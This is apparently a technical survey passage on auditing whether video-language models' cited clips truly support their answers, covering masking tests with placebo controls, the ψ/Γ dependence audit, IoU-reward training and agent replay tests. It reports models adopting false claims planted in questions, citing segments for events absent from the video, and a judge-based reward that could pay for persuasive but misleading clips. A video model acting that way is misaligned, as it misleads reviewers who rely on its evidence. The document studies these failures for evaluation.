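Stating a claim can also lead a model to agree with it. When Zhang and colleagues put a wrong answer into unanswerable questions ("Is it an accordion?"), VideoLLaMA3-7B adopted it 71% of the time under the plain prompt, and GPT-6.1 Terra did so 6% of the time. A model like VideoLLaMA3-7B would confirm most claims from a clip that shows nothing relevant, and the test would reveal this only if it included false claims.

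If a citation has several segments, a leave-one-out check like the one behind VES-Bench can also expose guesses. People have to watch a sample of the clips to tell a guess from an unnecessary segment, and to check the judge in general.

These errors would carry over into training if a developer rewarded a model whenever a second model could recover the right answer from its citation. This reward needs no annotated times, and it could accept the three-second clip of the label switch that IoU rejects. But with GPT-5.4 at one frame per second as the judge, the model would have been rewarded for the 42 insufficient sets in the audit and given no reward for the 40 sufficient ones. The reward also has to depend on whether the judge reaches the correct verdict. If it depends on whether the judge accepts the claim, the model gets the same reward for a persuasive clip of something that never happened.

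### Different viewers, and clips that mislead

A clip that is sufficient for one viewer may not be sufficient for another. A model that receives eight frames per second can examine a half-second flash that a person misses at normal speed, but it can also misread an event that a person would often recognise. Even a single model's accuracy can depend on how the video is prepared. Seed-2.0-Pro, the best model on Moment-Video, answered 39.6% of the questions correctly when its own system prepared the video and 24.0% when it received at most one frame per second. A result from one setting therefore doesn't show what the model could decide in another, let alone what a reviewer could.

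The frame limit can also make the full video a poor baseline. A model that receives 64 frames of a ten-minute video will probably miss the label switch. It may do better with the three-second clip simply because the frames are closer together. That is a real advantage of the citation, but it also makes the full-video result easy for such a model to match.

A more serious problem arises when a clip convinces every viewer of a false claim. Suppose the worker puts a new label on the package at 128 seconds, notices the mistake, and puts the old one back at 170. The model's answer is that the package left with the wrong address, and the cited segment runs from 127 to 130 seconds. Every viewer might accept this answer because the clip doesn't show the correction, and their agreement would make the error look more reliable. The segment isn't sufficient evidence, but viewers would have to watch more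 of the video to find that out.

Claims about final results, causes or intentions can be overturned by footage that the model left out, so reviewers should sometimes watch the full video even when the clip seemed convincing. Claims that only describe a visible event are much safer. For example, "The worker put a new label on the package at 128 seconds" remains true whatever happens at 170 seconds, and a reviewer can accept it after watching three seconds of video.

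## Experiments that hide the evidence, and what training on IoU changes

A clip-only test keeps only the cited segment of the video. In a masking test, the experimenter instead hides that segment, usually by turning its frames black, and checks whether the model's answer changes. If it doesn't, the model didn't need those frames.

### Why the test needs a control

If the answer changes, the conclusion is less certain. Suppose a model outputs the claim that the worker switched the label, but no longer outputs it when the experimenter blacks out the frames that show the switch. The model may have relied on those frames, but black frames are unusual input and might disturb it wherever they appear. The experimenter has to black out the same number of frames elsewhere in the video and compare the two effects. The comprehensiveness difference from the previous section has no such control, so a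 model that does worse after any edit can score well on it.

Another problem arises if the model writes a new answer after each edit. When the new interval differs from the old one, the experimenter can't tell whether the edit removed the model's evidence or the model just made a different guess. Jin and colleagues avoid this by keeping the answer fixed and measuring the probability the model assigns to it.

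### The fixed-answer audit

The fixed answer is the annotated interval, written out as text. Let ℓ(x) be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives this text when it receives the video x and the query, averaged over the text's tokens (short pieces of text). Jin and colleagues compute it for the original video x, for a version x_E with the event's frames edited, and for a "placebo" version x_O with as many frames edited at random places outside the event. Then

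evidence drop: d_E = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x_E)

placebo drop: d_O = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x_O)

difference: ψ = d_E − d_O

The unit is the nat, and a drop of one nat per token divides a typical token's probability by about 2.7. If both edits reduce the model's performance by the same amount, however large, ψ is zero.

To measure the effect of training, Jin and colleagues subtract the base model's ψ from the trained model's and average over the questions that both models answer with an IoU of at least 0.5:

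Γ = average of (ψ of the trained model − ψ of the base model)

For example, one Charades-STA query is "another person is fixing a doorknob", and the event starts at 13.2 seconds and ends at 23.7 seconds. The models receive two frames per second, so x_E hides about 21 frames of the repair and x_O hides about 21 other frames.

The next table shows the result for one test question. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a version that Jin and colleagues trained to depend on the evidence returned the same correct interval. The edit replaced frames with ones from another video.

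| Model | Evidence drop | Placebo drop | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.06 | 0.11 | −0.05 |
| Trained to depend on the evidence | 3.81 | 0.00 | 3.81 |

The two answers have the same IoU, but ψ differs by 3.86 nats per token. Without the event, the trained model gives a typical token of the answer about 2% of the probability it gave with the event present. For the base model the figure is 94%, and removing other frames lowers the probability slightly more than removing the event does.

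Two training runs that differ only in their random seed also get slightly different values. When Jin and colleagues compared such runs, the 95% intervals for Γ reached as far as 0.23 from zero with black frames and 0.31 with replaced frames. They call these limits the audit's resolution and count only a larger Γ as an effect.

### More accuracy, no more dependence

Jin and colleagues audited five models trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They fine-tuned one on the annotated times of 2,400 Charades-STA examples. They trained another, IoU-GRPO, by sampling eight answers to each question and reinforcing those with a higher IoU. The other three, TimeZero, VideoChat-R1 and Time-R1, are public models that other researchers trained with IoU rewards. Time-R1 uses the same method as TimeZero. All changes in the table are relative to Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

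| Model | Change in R@0.5 (points) | Γ, black frames | Change in how often the answer follows a moved event (points) | Intervals returned for all-black videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | – | – | 12% |
| Fine-tuned on annotated times | +9.4 | −0.09 | +7.0 | 78% |
| IoU-GRPO | +13.6 | 0.00 | +8.7 | 32% |
| TimeZero | +19.8 | −0.08 | +16.2 | 97% |
| Time-R1 | +12.2 | +0.02 | +15.3 | 80% |
| VideoChat-R1 | +20.1 | +0.05 | +20.8 | 100% (its format has no way to decline) |

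All five models gained accuracy, but the audit did not detect that any of them depends on the event's frames more than the base model does. The base model's ψ is only about 0.2, so a model's dependence could roughly double without counting as an effect. A doubling is unlikely here, though, because none of the 95% intervals for Γ in this table extends further than 0.16 from zero.

The result held in two further checks. Jin and colleagues audited four models again (all but VideoChat-R1) on 600 questions from other videos, and Γ stayed between −0.07 and +0.05. They had trained their IoU-GRPO model on only 16 frames per video, so they trained two more at the audit's rate of two frames per second. These gained about 16 points, with Γ values of +0.04 and −0.07.

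A Γ near zero doesn't mean that the models ignore the event. Jin and colleagues also had models write new answers to 1,000 questions after each edit:

| Model | R@0.5, original video | Other frames black | Event's frames black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 48.9% | 54.3% | 17.0% |
| Fine-tuned on annotated times | 61.2% | 62.0% | 28.5% |
| IoU-GRPO | 63.7% | 66.8% | 25.0% |

When the event is hidden, the base model loses 69% of the correct answers it gives when other frames are hidden instead. IoU-GRPO loses 63%, and the fine-tuned model loses 54%. The two trained models still depend on the event for most of their correct answers, but for a smaller share than before training.

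The answers that became correct after IoU-GRPO training also relied on the video. When the event was hidden, 24% of them stayed correct, compared with 88% when other frames were hidden. So the extra accuracy isn't simply blind guessing, even though training didn't increase the model's dependence on the video.

Blacking out frames can hint at where the event is, which makes the remaining correct answers hard to interpret. Accuracy rises when the frames outside the event are black, probably because the event has to be in the frames still visible. When the event itself is black, the gap matches the annotated span exactly, so a model could cite the gap. The fine-tuned model was right on 28.5% of these questions with the event hidden, but on 9.1% with the whole video black. Part of the difference may come from the gap, and part from the frames around it.

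### Answers to a black video

The simplest masking test blacks out the whole video. Qwen2.5-VL-7B returned an interval for 12% of all-black videos before fine-tuning and for 78% after fine-tuning on 2,400 annotated times. The share of all questions it answered correctly from black video rose from 0.7% to 14%. Every training example had an interval as its answer, so the model probably learned that an interval is always expected and where one usually falls.

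This matters for reviewers because some claims are about events that never happened. Jin and colleagues asked models to search a video for events described in sentences about a different video. The base model declined 11.9% of these queries and the fine-tuned model declined 0.3%. So a reviewer who asks the fine-tuned model for evidence of a false claim will almost always get a segment, with no warning that the event isn't in the video.

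How often a model answers black videos also depends heavily on the prompt. When the query came before the video instead of after it, the untrained base model answered 58% of black videos. Declining to answer doesn't prove that a model depends on the video either. Another model in the study, trained to prefer clean videos over corrupted ones, answered only 2.5% of black videos, but its Γ was −0.03.

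### Following an event without needing it

The three public models did better in the test that moves the event's frames, in which Jin and colleagues swap them with an equally long block elsewhere in the video. These models' intervals followed the event to its new position (with an IoU of at least 0.5) 15 to 21 points more often than the base model's. The gains from fine-tuning and IoU-GRPO, 7 and 9 points, could be due to chance.

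This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that dependence didn't rise, because a model that can use the frames to place its answer may also have another way to reach it. Suppose a model can recognise a label switch and has also learned that workers usually switch labels near the end of a handling scene. If the experimenter moves the switch to the start, the model recognises it and cites the seconds there. If the experimenter blacks out a switch near the end, the model relies on the usual timing and still favours the right seconds.

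Training with an IoU reward can strengthen both routes because the reward doesn't depend on which route produced the interval. Γ would then stay near zero even though the model had become better at finding events.

### Training a model to need the event

Since ψ comes from the model's own probabilities, Jin and colleagues could build it into the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Let r(x) be the log-probability of the annotated answer under the model in training minus that under the frozen base model, this time summed over the tokens. For each training example and type of edit, the loss is

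L_edit = softplus(−β[r(x) − r(x_E)]) + softplus(−β[r(x_O) − r(x_E)]) + max(0, d_O − 1.25·d_O,base − 0.10)

and the full loss is

L = α · (−log-probability of the annotated answer on the original video) + Σ w · L_edit

Here softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ), which is close to zero when z is very negative and grows with z. The sum runs over the types of edit, and w is the weight of each. The parts work as follows:

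- **Evidence margin.** The first term shrinks when editing the event lowers the answer's probability more than it did in the base model.
- **Placebo contrast.** In the second term, r(x_O) − r(x_E) is the rise in ψ over the base model, summed over the tokens. A model that reacts equally to every edit gains nothing here.
- **Placebo bound.** The third term is a penalty that starts when the model's placebo drop is clearly larger than the base model's. If the base model's is 0.04 nats, the penalty starts at 0.15.
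- **Clean supervision.** The α term rewards giving the annotated times when the video is intact. The larger α is, the more training favours accuracy over dependence.

The placebo terms turned out to be essential:

| Training | Change in R@0.5 (points) | Evidence drop | Placebo drop | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean supervision only | +9.4 | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| With the evidence margin | +6.7 | 2.44 | 1.65 | +0.54 |
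| With the margin and the contrast | −3.8 | 2.80 | 0.49 | +2.05 |
| With all the terms | +4.4 | 1.82 | 0.01 | +1.63 |

With only the evidence margin added, the model learned to lose confidence after almost any edit. Hiding the evidence caused a large drop of 2.44, but hiding irrelevant frames caused a drop two thirds as large, which would not have been detected in a masking test without a control.

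With all the terms, hiding the event lowered R@0.5 to 8.7%, compared with 55.8% when other frames were hidden. The model also almost never answered a black video.

However, the model might have learned to check whether the frames at the answer's own times look damaged, regardless of the query. To test this, Jin and colleagues used videos with two annotated events, A and B. They kept A's interval as the fixed answer but asked about B. If the model uses the query, hiding B should hurt more than hiding A. Relative to the base, the effect reversed for ten of the eleven trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, TimeZero and Time-R1 that they tested. For VideoChat-R1, the effect shrank by half to two thirds but didn't reverse, so its trained versions still respond partly to the position of the edit.

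Most of the added dependence affects whether the model answers at all. In a separate audit of the version trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the timestamps contributed only 0.07 to Γ. The rest came from the tags around the answer and from the first token, which commits the model to either a time or a refusal. Some of the added dependence remained when Jin and colleagues forced the models to return an interval. Relative to the base, hiding the event lowered this version's score by 15 points more than hiding other frames did, compared with 5 points more for the fine-tuned model.

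### What the added dependence costs

Training with the new objective alone raises accuracy by 4.4 points, about half the gain from ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. Raising α from 0.25 to 1 increases the gain from 2.1 to 6.7 points but lowers Γ from 2.03 to 1.03. When training starts from VideoChat-R1, the objective lowers R@0.5 by 2.7 points. On QVHighlights, a second benchmark, the objective does not improve Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while ordinary fine-tuning improves it by 6.8 points.

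Training TimeLens-8B on the objective with α at 0.5 raised its score on Charades-STA by 20.9 points, mostly by fitting it to that dataset's labels. On the 870 questions that have both Charades-STA and TimeLens labels, the same training lowered R@0.5 under the TimeLens labels from 62.4% to 42.9%.

A model that can decline will sometimes decline when the evidence is present. The version trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 5.2% of queries about events that were in the video, compared with 0.3% for the base model. Under one rewording of the instruction, a version with a different random seed returned no interval for 65% of questions on unedited videos.

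Adding the objective to IoU-GRPO avoids most of these drawbacks. In two runs, the combination gained 15.3 and 15.9 points, about the same as IoU-GRPO alone, and Γ rose to about 0.9. The trained model returned an interval for at least 99% of the questions under each of eight wordings. But it was less likely than the base model to decline a query about another video, so a reviewer would get more segments for false claims.

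Jin and colleagues' results give no reason to expect that more dependence (a higher Γ) makes a model more reliable when events fall in unusual places. They compared 210 questions whose events occur at similar positions to those in the training data with 742 whose events don't. Ordinary fine-tuning gained 19.5 points on the first group and 7.0 on the second. The new objective gained 8.1 and 2.8 points, so both methods kept about a third of their gain on the second group. IoU-GRPO added no dependence but kept half of its gain, with 27.1 points on the first group and 13.6 on the second. The first group is small, which limits the comparison.

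### Replaying the evidence of a video agent

AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability*, tested an agent that searches a long video before answering multiple-choice questions. The agent picks stretches of the video, a model describes their frames in text, and the agent answers from the descriptions. For each question, the researchers replayed the last steps three times with the same frames and three times with the frames scrambled beyond recognition, and counted how often the answer differed from the original.

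Scrambling the frames changed the answer in 63.9% of replays, but the answer also changed in 34.6% of replays with intact frames, because the model describes the same frames differently each time. The effect of losing the evidence is therefore 29.3 percentage points, less than half the estimate without the control.

This control differs from the one that Jin and colleagues use. Replaying intact frames shows how much the answer varies without any edit, while hiding frames elsewhere shows how the model reacts to an edit in the wrong place. An agent that changed its answer whenever any frame looked strange would score high on the replay test and near zero on ψ.

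The average effect was stable, with almost the same result in three independent runs, but the scores for single questions were not. With k replays of each kind, if the answer changes with probability p after scrambling and q with intact frames, the standard deviation of the score is

√([p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / k)

For a question with the average rates, 0.64 and 0.35, the standard error of the difference is 0.39 after three replays, which is larger than the average effect of 0.29, and still 0.21 after ten. Of the 372 questions that scored exactly zero after three replays, 180 had a positive score after ten and 70 had a negative one. A masking test can therefore support a statement about a model over many claims, but a reviewer can learn very little about a single citation from a few replays.

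The scores also barely correlated with the IoU between the agent's evidence and the annotated span (rank correlation 0.09). More than half of the correct answers, 293 of 568, came from evidence that didn't overlap the annotated span. Scrambling that evidence still changed those answers 32.5 percentage points more often than replaying it intact. Some of these frames may well have been good evidence that the annotators didn't mark, although a misleading frame can also lead an agent to the right answer.

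### Asking again after a correct answer

In *On the Consistency of Video Large Language Models in Temporal Comprehension*, Jung, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested models only on predictions that already had an IoU of at least 0.5. They then rephrased the query, moved the event to another place in the video, or asked the model whether the event occurred in the interval it had just predicted. The yes-or-no questions included altered descriptions and reversed wording, so always answering "yes" would score about 50%.

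The table shows how often some of the models passed each test on videos from Charades-STA. The last two rows show TimeChat after further training.

| Model | R@0.5 | Same moment after rephrasing | Followed the moved event | Right about its own interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.6% | 85.7% | 71.7% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o | 28.5% | 74.3% | 32.8% | 62.4% |
| TimeChat | 30.5% | 82.1% | 18.5% | 45.9% |
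| TimeChat, fine-tuned on annotated times | 55.8% | 91.3% | 18.9% | 30.0% |
| TimeChat, also trained to check and correct times | 76.2% | 90.8% | 47.5% | 58.8% |

These models are old, and newer ones may do much better, but the effect of fine-tuning is still informative. Fine-tuning raised TimeChat's R@0.5 by 25 points but hardly changed how often it followed a moved event, and its answers about its own intervals got worse. The extra training in the last row, which used altered queries and wrong times that the model had to correct, improved both its ability to follow moved events and its answers about its own intervals. Jung and colleagues suggest that most models rely more on the wording of the query than on the video.

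Like Jin and colleagues, they found that training on annotated times can raise overlap scores without making a model rely more on the video. However, the public models trained with IoU rewards did follow moved events more often. The two studies used different base models as well as different training, so the reward may not be the only reason for the difference. As the audit showed, a model that follows a moved event may not need its frames, so the moved-event test can't replace the masking test.

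### Relied on, but not proof

These tests help a reviewer to judge a model's habits, but they don't show whether a particular segment proves the claim.

A model can depend heavily on frames that mislead it. In the study by AlHamidi and colleagues, scrambling the evidence also changed wrong answers about 19 to 24 points more often than replaying it intact did. At the packing table, a model might infer a label switch from the way the worker leans over the package from 100 to 126 seconds. Hiding those seconds would change its answer, so the segment would pass the masking test even though the reviewer wouldn't see the switch in it.

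Redundant evidence causes the opposite error. For example, the packing-table camera may record both the switch and the old and new addresses. If an experimenter hides only the switch, the model can still answer from the addresses, so the drop is close to zero, even though a clip of the switch with a little context would convince a reviewer.

Hiding the alternatives together can distinguish a model that has redundant evidence from one that is guessing. The experimenter hides the switch alone, then the two addresses alone, then all three, each time with a control that hides the same number of frames elsewhere. If the model keeps its answer after the first two edits but not the third, it was using the video and had two ways to reach that answer. If it keeps its answer after all three, it is probably guessing or using evidence that the experimenter hasn't found. To rule out undiscovered evidence,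 the experimenter has to search the rest of the video.
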